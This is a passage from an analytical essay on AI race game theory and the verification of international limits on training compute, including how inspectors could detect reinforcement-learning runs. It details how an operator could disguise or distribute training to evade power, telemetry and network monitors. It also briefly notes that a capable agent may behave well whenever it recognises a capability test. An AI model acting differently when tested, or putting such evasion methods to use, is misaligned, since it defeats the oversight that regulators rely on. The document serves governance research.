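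Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it finishes a model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody may use the model to help develop later ones, except on safety work, which gives people a little time to study it first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own waiting period is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants for everyone.

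The six-week delay is similarly small, about a ninth of the shorter period Amodei had in mind in September. It applies to pretraining, so by itself it doesn't limit RL on models that Anthropic already has. Diario TI reports that he calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous and hostile account of Amodei's plans.

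Belief in extinction risk has sometimes restrained individuals more than it has restrained their employers. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. But one resignation doesn't stop a training run, and the company loses someone who might have objected to the next run.

### Are the warnings sincere?

Some critics explain the gap between words and conduct more simply, saying the warnings are exaggerated or serve the companies that issue them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself, even if Amodei means what he says. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules only companies with large legal teams can meet would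 let the leaders shut others out. He also asks who would restrain the officials in charge of the off switch.

Other sceptics doubt the danger itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think ordinary safety engineering and regulation can handle most of the risks. They worry that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile. If they are correct, companies that keep developing AI despite their own warnings are roughly right to continue, though their reasons are mistaken.

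Marketing explains some of the record. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and signing a sentence about extinction requires no sacrifice. Marketing explains the later conduct less well. Anthropic held back frontier models while a rival released several, and a firm that cared only about its share price would not have done so at that time. Delay can also have ordinary commercial motives, such as avoiding a lawsuit like the one California brought against OpenAI. Still, a fair number of these people probably believe what they say.

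Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives a believer's reasons for continuing to develop AI. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He also thinks a careful company can improve other companies' practices, since they copy those that attract good staff, and that it has more influence when it leads the field. He admits that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei asserts AI can be built safely without explaining why he believes it or how he would find out in time that he was wrong.

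### A two-country example

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gains 6 points. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 5. If both race, neither gains anything. If either races, there is also a probability $p$ of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100 points. The expected payoffs are then as follows.

| This country's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
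|---|---|---|
| Hold back | $6$ | $-5 - 100p$ |
| Race | $10 - 100p$ | $-100p$ |

If the other country holds back, racing is better only when $10 - 100p > 6$, that is, when $p$ is below 4 per cent. If the other country races, racing is better by 5 points whatever $p$ is, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way. So when $p$ is below 4 per cent, a country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

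Above 4 per cent, mutual restraint becomes stable, since a country that broke it would harm itself. But mutual racing is stable too. At $p$ = 10 per cent, two racing countries can each expect −10, but if only one stops, it can expect −15. So both may agree that racing is a disaster and still be unable to stop on their own.

What a country needs is confidence in the other. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability $s$, it should hold back itself when

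$$s > \frac{5}{1 + 100p}$$

At $p$ = 5 per cent it has to be 83 per cent sure of its rival. At 10 per cent it needs to be 45 per cent sure, and at 25 per cent only 19 per cent sure. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, so on these numbers he would need some reassurance, but not much. Greater fear reduces that need but never removes it completely. Anthropic has behaved roughly this way since February, offering to slow down on terms that depend on what its rivals do.

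The result changes if a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely. A country that holds back against a racer loses 5 points, so holding back is better only if the second racer would add more than 5 percentage points of risk. If each country's programme has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the two together have a 19 per cent chance. The second programme then adds 9 percentage points, and holding back is best even against a racer. With independent risks, this is true whenever each programme's risk is between about 5.3 and 95 per cent.

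The risks may not be independent, though. If both countries use the same methods, they may fail in the same way, and the second programme then adds little risk. In Gan's model, whether the second racer should stop depends on whether the first to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can, a second racer raises the risk from 75 to 80 per cent, which is exactly 5 points, so holding back and racing come out equal. If both run to completion, the total risk is 99 per cent, and the second racer should clearly stop.

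Writers on this subject disagree about which classic game the AI race resembles. In this example, it depends on two quantities.

| Risk if one country races | Second racer adds less than 5 points | Second racer adds more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 per cent | Prisoner's dilemma: always race | Chicken: do the opposite of the other |
| Above 4 per cent | Stag hunt: do the same as the other | Always hold back |

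Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Repeated play and the prospect of a pre-emptive strike make the outcome worse, and cooperation becomes possible only when he adds shared existential risks. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) describes the race as a stag hunt instead, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks it is closer to chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Of the three games, chicken is the worst for a frightened country, because its fear lets the other country win.

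The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both powers. In the example, this holds for any pair of countries in the bottom right of the table, and for a pair in the bottom left that trust each other enough. Lawfare has published an argument for a truce that doesn't depend on extinction risk. In that argument, the closer two powers are in AI, the more each stands to lose from a race, while cooperation would let both get powerful AI at about the same time and keep the present balance between them. A country far ahead would find this less convincing.

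### Whose fear counts?

The example assumes that both countries agree on $p$. Suppose instead that American leaders put it at 10 per cent and Chinese leaders at 2 per cent. China then expects 8 from racing alone and 6 from restraint, so it races. The Americans, who can see this, expect −15 from holding back and −10 from racing, so they race too. They would race even if their estimate rose to 50 per cent, because racing would still be better by 5 points. Unless a second racer adds substantial risk, the less worried country's decision to race leads the other to race as well.

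The follower may also gain less from a deal. A mutual halt would leave China several months behind, possibly for good, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If mutual restraint were worth 1 point to the follower instead of 6, the follower would prefer a deal to racing alone only if it put $p$ above 9 per cent. Salib would have the United States threaten to slow China down if it refuses, which would make racing less attractive to Beijing even if Beijing were no more worried about extinction.

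A more serious problem is that many people fear their rival's AI more than their own, and this kind of belief in extinction risk makes the race worse. Suppose each country thinks its own programme carries a 2 per cent risk and the other's 20 per cent, and that whichever programme finishes first determines the outcome. If both race and are equally likely to finish first, each puts the risk at 11 per cent. If the other country races, racing has a payoff of −11 and holding back −25. If the other holds back, racing has a payoff of 8 and holding back 6. Each country therefore races whatever the other does. If its fear of the rival's programme doubles to 40 per cent, the advantage of racing when the other races grows from 14 points to 24.

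A similar argument appears in Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, and in the US Treasury secretary's view that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American labs to stay ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances. The argument probably depends most on the assumption that victory is safe, and neither government has published much evidence for that assumption.

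Companies fit the example even less well than countries do. There are more of them, and one that races may be enough to undo the others' restraint. If a company has five rivals and each is 80 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 33 per cent, which is below the 45 per cent needed at $p$ = 10 per cent. A company that stops can also lose its customers and best staff to the others. Companies can't easily fix this with a contract, because competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking competition law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

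He now wants Congress to supply it. Diario TI describes a proposed law under which frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new model or use it internally, and regulators could block training as well as release. That would cover the models that current laws mostly miss. An agency would set capability thresholds that a developer could not pass without matching safety improvements, though the proposal doesn't say what the thresholds should be. The request is sensible for someone who believes in the risk and would lose too much by slowing down alone, but its success depends on the government sharing at least some of that belief.

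### What governments and voters want

President Trump doesn't seem to believe in extinction risk. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful handling (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would stifle the technology. After Amodei's September essay, he had said that "whoever wins AI wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Someone who reasons this way either puts $p$ low or expects the winner to be safe.

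China's government has supported multilateral oversight of AI in principle, endorsing it at the UN Security Council in September 2025 while the American representative rejected "centralized control and global governance". China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls this a reversal of their positions two years earlier. But Beijing doesn't trust American calls to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in Chinese state media, accepts that the superpowers once made arms agreements because both wanted to avoid annihilation, but suspects that Washington would now use the language of arms control to lock in its lead.

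Amodei gave Beijing some grounds for that suspicion. His plan combines slower American development with tighter chip controls on China, and limits any slowdown to the size of the American lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She expects that no lead will ever feel large enough, because officials respond more to a general sense of threat than to measurements.

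The United States may lose less than officials assume by holding back while China races. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice their present lag, if they couldn't follow American work. If the loss from holding back were 1 point in the example instead of 5, a country that put $p$ at 10 per cent would need to be only 14 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too, instead of 45 per cent.

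American voters appear more cautious than their president. In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if it slowed development. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute the same year, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. The Institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and "until proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with. Both polls predate the break-ins of 2026. The polls show that restraint would be popular, but few voters choose a president on this issue.

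Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). To pass, it would need support from people who currently see AI as a race to win.

### Restraint that others can see

In the stag hunt part of the example, a country or company is already frightened enough to hold back, but it needs to know what the other is doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches much the same conclusion from a more elaborate model, in which rivals can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear partly deters a state that would share in the catastrophe it risks, but not enough to stop it from cheating to reach AGI first, so the other side must be able to detect cheating. Restraint can also fail when both sides want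 it, if one doubts that the other will make its actions visible. RAND adds that a government that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove anything to a rival.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. AI companies have started a small trial of this idea. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic much like an employee's, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Musk wrote that Amodei was right but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, also said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could at most withhold new capabilities from the public.

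Amodei says the evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. The labs volunteered for inspection and agreed to admit these evaluators, but thezvi reports that the labs have not given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect their trade secrets. States have usually kept weapons inspectors out for much the same reason.

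## Can an inspector recognise a reinforcement-learning run?

Suppose a government let foreign inspectors into its data centres despite its worries about trade secrets. To enforce a limit on training, the inspectors would have to tell chips that are changing a model's parameters from chips that are only running a finished model for customers. Researchers can already do this fairly well for ordinary training. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because a large part of a run is inference, in which the chips run the model without changing its parameters.

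At least one draft treaty depends on the distinction between training a model and running one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would ban large new training runs but let companies keep running existing models, so its monitoring of chips starts with finding out whether a chip is being used for training or for running a model.

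### Why RL looks like ordinary use

A model produces a rollout the way a chatbot produces an answer, and developers often use separate machines for this than for training. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a model of that name, describes a trainer that updates the parameters, a pool of inference servers that generate rollouts, and a small program that sends rollouts to the trainer and new parameters to the servers. The inference servers run standard software for serving models.

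An inspector who examined those servers would correctly conclude that they were doing inference. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a chip's activity is likely to look very similar whether a model is answering questions about sports or about cybersecurity. It probably also looks the same whether the answers go to a customer or to a scoring program. A developer could also save the answers, then score them and train on them a month later in another building, though the model would learn less from old attempts than from fresh ones.

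Rollout machines also need little contact with the rest of the system. In pretraining, the chips exchange parameter updates about once a second, so developers place them close together with very fast connections. A rollout machine receives tasks, sends back text, and occasionally gets a new version of the model.

A developer can also skip pretraining by starting with a model that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively, for the computation used to train these models. A developer who adds RL to either model benefits from that computation without having to perform it.

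### How small a run can be

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token. It attempts 1 million tasks 16 times each and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, or 1.6 × 10^11 tokens in all. Generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so the total is

$$(2 + 6) \times 10^{11} \times 1.6 \times 10^{11} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

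| Limit | FLOP | Example run as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 0.13% |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 1.3% |
| Scher and colleagues, ban on any new run | 10^24 | 13% |
| Scher and colleagues, ban on post-training | 10^23 | 128% |

At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the run in about nine hours, and 100 would take about 37 days. A hundred H100s cost roughly $3 million in 2025.

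Since the European and Californian totals include RL, a frontier company that has already crossed a threshold gains nothing by keeping its RL phase small, but a company that downloads someone else's model might benefit from doing so. If the original model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, this run adds under 3 per cent, far below the European Commission's one-third guideline for modified models.

The run would narrowly exceed the post-training cap of 10^23. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international limits, and only the one with this cap bans post-training above a numerical threshold.

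The example is heavily simplified. It leaves out the computation needed to read task descriptions and tool output, score the attempts, and keep track of long texts. It also assumes that the developer learns from every rollout, but under the update formula for RL, a task on which all 16 attempts get the same score contributes nothing, so the developer can leave it out of the update. Chips usually run well below 40 per cent of their rated speed when they generate text, because they spend most of the time waiting for data from memory.

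Suppose instead that generation runs at 10 per cent of the rated speed and the developer trains on a third of the rollouts. The run then uses 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the cap. It still needs about 11 hours on 10,000 chips, with four-fifths of that time spent on generation. Longer tasks use more compute. With 100,000 tokens per attempt, the original example would use 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the limit set by the draft treaty's general ban but only about an eighth of the European threshold.

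None of this says how dangerous such a run would be. That depends on the starting model and the tasks, and FLOP measures neither.

### How much computation companies spend on RL

Nobody outside the frontier companies seems to have a good figure for how much computation they use for RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling up RL thin. In January, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that the labs were intently focused on increasing RL computation and were getting major capability gains from it. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied, says Cursor disclosed that it had spent more on RL than on pretraining for its coding model Composer 1.5. Even if that is accurate, one product is weak support for the post's wider claim that post-training now exceeds pretraining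 at frontier labs.

There are better figures for the share of computation that companies use for final training runs of all kinds. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts it at 9.6 per cent of research and development computation for OpenAI, 12.3 per cent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for its rival MiniMax. A rule that counts only the run that produced a finished model therefore misses most of the computation used to develop it. Some of that missed computation is presumably experimental RL, in which agents act on real computers just as they do in the final run.

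### Spreading a run over many sites

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system that developers have already used to train a model by RL across scattered sites. Some machines generate rollouts, others check that those machines used the right model, and a third group updates the parameters. The machines that generate rollouts do most of the computation and can use consumer graphics cards. They keep working with the old parameters until the new ones arrive, so a slow connection delays training only slightly.

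*AuroraRL* (2026) presents a similar design, with one central trainer and rollout machines spread over several cloud companies or regions. The trainer sends out only the changes to the parameters, and the rollout machines may be one version behind.

The example run would fit this pattern easily. At about four bytes per token, all 16 million rollouts come to 640 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. If the developer updates the model after every 1,000 tasks, 100 chips would take about 54 minutes per update. At one byte per parameter, a copy of the model is 100 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can download in 13 minutes. A model with many inactive parameters would be larger. Frontier companies have big data centres and little reason to work this way, so there is not much evidence on how well it would suit their largest models.

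MIRI has studied a related loophole in its own draft treaty, which requires registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. An evader could divide thousands of chips into smaller groups and connect them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises a simulation of this, which extrapolates from the efficiency measured in published distributed-training experiments to networks much larger than any researchers have tried. In response to the results, MIRI added a memory limit to the treaty, so a cluster must also be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s.

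In the simulation, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many nodes. MIRI expects that such an operation would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and that informants, inspections or chip tracking would very probably expose it.

This seems right for an attempt to train a frontier model from scratch, provided the extrapolation holds, but it isn't very reassuring about RL on a downloaded model. Seven nodes of 16 H100s could complete the example run in about 33 days, and a few people could probably keep seven nodes secret. The memory limit would make the trainer's job harder, because training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,600 gigabytes here. The trainer would have to span two nodes or update only some of the parameters. Rollout machines need just 100 or 200 gigabytes for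 the model itself and would stay well under the limit.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an innovation making much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose a major risk to the agreement and its verification, possibly with little warning.

### What power readings reveal

Training leaves physical traces. After a chip works out how to correct the model's parameters, it rewrites them, and its power draw dips briefly because it is mostly moving data in and out of memory.

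In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models left out of its training data. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier built with examples of only the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth disguise hid brief LoRA updates, which change only a small set of add-on parameters, among a great deal of real inference. The classifier caught this 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and adding a rule that looks for a dip in power raised the rate to at least 98 per cent.

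Chips also report their own power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings, taken once a second, to recognise training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and retrained the detector to catch them. The detector did worst against disguises designed using knowledge of how it worked, catching 43 to 87 per cent of those it had not seen before. An operator who controls the software could also falsify the readings, so this method needs tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't exist yet.

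Neither team lists RL among the kinds of training it tested. Their methods would probably recognise the trainer in an RL run, since it corrects and rewrites parameters as other training does. But they would classify the rollout machines, which may make up most of the system, as inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), in a passage on decentralised training, cites a reported ratio of about one part training computation to four parts inference. At that ratio, only 20 of the 100 chips in the example would show any sign of training.

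Twenty chips used for training are hard to find in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's detector misclassifies other work as training about 3 per cent of the time. If that rate held among 10,000 chips serving customers, about 300 would be wrongly flagged at any given moment. An inspector could rule most of them out by watching each chip for longer, but only if the errors were brief and random.

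Disguising a run also adds proportionally less chip time in RL than in pretraining. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. At 69 per cent, a pretraining run needs about 3.3 times as much chip time. In an RL run where training takes a fifth of the chip time, the disguise slows only that fifth, and the total rises by about 45 per cent.

An inspector can also record what permitted work looks like on the operator's own chips and raise an alarm at anything else, which requires no examples of cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 running a small model, with bursts of training hidden inside declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This is encouraging for systems whose chips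 alternate between rollouts and updates, but a chip that only generates rollouts would match the recording and raise no alarm.

An operator could also sabotage the recording of honest work used to set the monitor's alarm threshold, by secretly training while it is made. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the recording exceeded it. When he added 18 five-second stretches of training (90 seconds in total) to the 340 honest stretches, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed one of the disguised training runs entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

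A meter on a whole building would be much less intrusive than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a method for detecting training from the rhythm in a building's power use as thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results. In simulated data, the method detects at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work between pauses, hides up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the method still detects 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model equally well.

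The method has yet to be tested on measurements from a real data centre, and it excludes training that doesn't proceed in a regular rhythm. It searches for rhythms of between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, but the example run on 10,000 chips would update the model about once every 32 seconds, so RL may often fall outside its range. A trainer might make several smaller updates in that time and produce a faster rhythm, but the rollout machines don't have to follow that rhythm. Regular batches of ordinary inference can also cause false alarms.

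### Checking the work a company declares

Inspectors could ask the company for a full account of what its chips did and check part of it, instead of guessing from outside. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European, American and British regimes all rely on computation figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a check could work. For training, the inspector picks two consecutive saved copies of the model at random, repeats the training between them, and checks whether the result matches the later copy. For inference, the inspector feeds a random sample of recorded prompts to the declared model and compares its answers with the recorded ones. This needn't take much computation. If 1 per cent of the 16 million rollouts in the example were false, rerunning 300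 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

Repeating a rollout exactly is difficult, however, because the model picks its words partly at random, different chips round numbers slightly differently, and a website the agent visited may have changed. The company would have to save the random choices and everything the agent's tools returned. INTELLECT-2 had a similar problem, since its trainers couldn't assume that rollouts from distant machines were genuine. It checks them using a kind of fingerprint of the model's internal calculations that tolerates small numerical differences. An inspector might be able to use the same technique.

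RL also makes it harder to guard against doctored training data, which a developer could use to give an innocent-looking run a hidden effect. One defence is to shuffle the data so that the developer can't plan its order, but in RL the model produces its data during training, so there is nothing to shuffle in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking how the developer generated the data instead, and notes that researchers have done only limited experiments on rerunning work of any kind.

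Even a perfect check of the declared work doesn't rule out additional work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power reading proves little by itself. Extra computation in principle uses extra electricity, but the energy needed for an operation also varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. From measurements on Nvidia A100s, they calculate that in the worst case a meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also found a schedule that hides at least 41 per cent.

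If the inspector can rerun the declared work under known operating conditions, and the operator accepts other tight restrictions, the limit falls sharply, to 5.9 per cent. But if the same figure applied to 10,000 H100s, that share of their peak capacity would still be enough to complete the example run in about two and a half days. The limit is deliberately cautious, so a real cheat might manage less.

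Network traffic might reveal more about RL than electricity use does. An ordinary service loads a model and may keep it for weeks, while a rollout machine needs new parameters after every update or two. Over 1,000 updates, each copy of the model in the example could receive up to 100 terabytes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a cluster so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. A developer could greatly reduce this traffic by sending only the changed parameters, as AuroraRL does, and then describe what remains as routine product updates.

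Rahman and Tajdari's detector learned to recognise the traffic between chips in ordinary training, and it caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised runs on several chips. The experiments used single machines with up to eight chips, so they don't show whether an inspector could recognise the lighter traffic between a trainer and rollout machines in another city.

Logs could connect each answer to the customer who requested it. An inspector can rerun the model to confirm that it wrote the answer, but the company could have invented the customer. Special hardware might eventually settle such questions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure processors built into data centres could verify some claims about post-training, including how much RL a developer performed. Nobody has yet built such a system at scale.

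### Limits based on capability or method

If FLOP is a poor guide to RL, lawmakers could limit something else. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds count training computation and attach no duties to inference, so a developer can stay below them by fine-tuning a smaller model or by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* would combine training and inference computation in a weighted sum of their logarithms. This may predict a model's ability better, but the inspector would have to verify a second number, and nobody knows when training starts how much inference people will run on the model.

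A capability threshold would apply once a model can do certain things, such as break into a well-defended network, so it would cover a small RL run that had a large effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends FLOP thresholds against this alternative, arguing that capability tests miss unknown kinds of failure, while regulators can measure computation objectively and act on it early. Cohen and colleagues' warning applies to these tests too, since a capable agent may behave well whenever it recognises one.

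Speed is a further problem. A regulator could require tests of the starting model and of saved copies during the run, but ten one-day tests would stretch a nine-hour run to more than ten days. That delay may be acceptable for the few runs that start from a very capable model, but it would be hard to justify for the many small experiments a company does every week.

A rule could instead restrict the training method. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that permitted medium-sized runs use only approved techniques. A stricter rule might ban RL on general-purpose models, or apply Osogami's limit on consecutive actions to training rollouts. That limit would address the long-term planning that worries Cohen and colleagues, and inspectors could check compliance by examining saved rollouts.

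The difficulty with a ban on RL is to define it. Suppose a developer using the simple update formula scores success as 1 and failure as 0, and replaces the average score $\bar{R}$ with zero. Failed rollouts then have no effect, and each successful one changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

This is the same update that trains a model to imitate a worked example, where the example is the model's own successful attempt. A developer could therefore do a simple form of RL and call it ordinary fine-tuning.

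To close that gap, a law would have to cover any training on a model's own outputs that the developer has selected or weighted by score. Such a law would also apply to companies that use a chatbot to write training text and keep the best of it, and to students who train small models this way. Lawmakers could exempt most of these with a low FLOP minimum and a test of what the starting model can do.

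A combined rule like this is probably better than a FLOP threshold alone, because it doesn't exempt a run just for being small. It wouldn't make a secret run easier to spot from outside, but it would give the company's engineers, and any outside evaluator working alongside them, a clear description of what to report.

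## What would a global limit on training need in order to work?

A worldwide limit on training needs a way to find AI chips, inspectors to watch them, and an authority that can order a run to stop. Several groups have drafted such limits, but the largest training run they would allow varies by a factor of 1,000. The size they choose largely determines how hard the limit would be to enforce.

### The proposals

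MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has full articles and a commentary. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. Anyone planning a permitted run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it beforehand and give officials supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical staff could later pause it if the model showed worrying capabilities.

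Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit for new models below the amount of compute used to train some existing ones. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24. The limit is low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of compute.

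A 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP. It would use tools such as firmware that lets a chip work only while it holds a current licence, so an authority could stop the chip by refusing to renew the licence. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP and ban those above 10^27. Both would also limit how fast a developer may compute. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the figures. The H100 equivalents in brackets assume about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

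| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on speeds above | Licence or monitoring of speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, and changes that make a model more capable | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
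| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is stricter than its limit on total training compute. A developer with the maximum 10^19 FLOP/s of computing capacity, using 40 per cent of it, would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit would allow the same run in about 289 days.

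MIRI's draft treaty leaves a gap that would let someone exceed its post-training limit on chips that nobody has to declare. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most anyone may keep outside a monitored site, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, and conclude that unmonitored chips are too slow for a forbidden run. But on the same assumptions, those chips would reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit for post-training, in 73 days. In about ten weeks, someone could download a capable model and give it more RL than the treaty allows. The draft mentions that the coalition might have to lower the limit to eight chips, which would increase the time needed to about five months.

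### Keeping new chips inside the system

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks. The authorities have to keep newly made chips inside the monitored system, find existing chips outside it, and prevent anyone from misusing the chips inside.

New chips are probably the easiest part, because so few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

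Inspectors at these plants could record each chip when it is made and track it through testing, packaging and shipping until it is installed at a declared site. Under MIRI's draft, governments give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and inspectors may watch the move. A plant that the coalition can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. If tracking failed altogether, the coalition could stop production everywhere, which is practical because there are so few plants.

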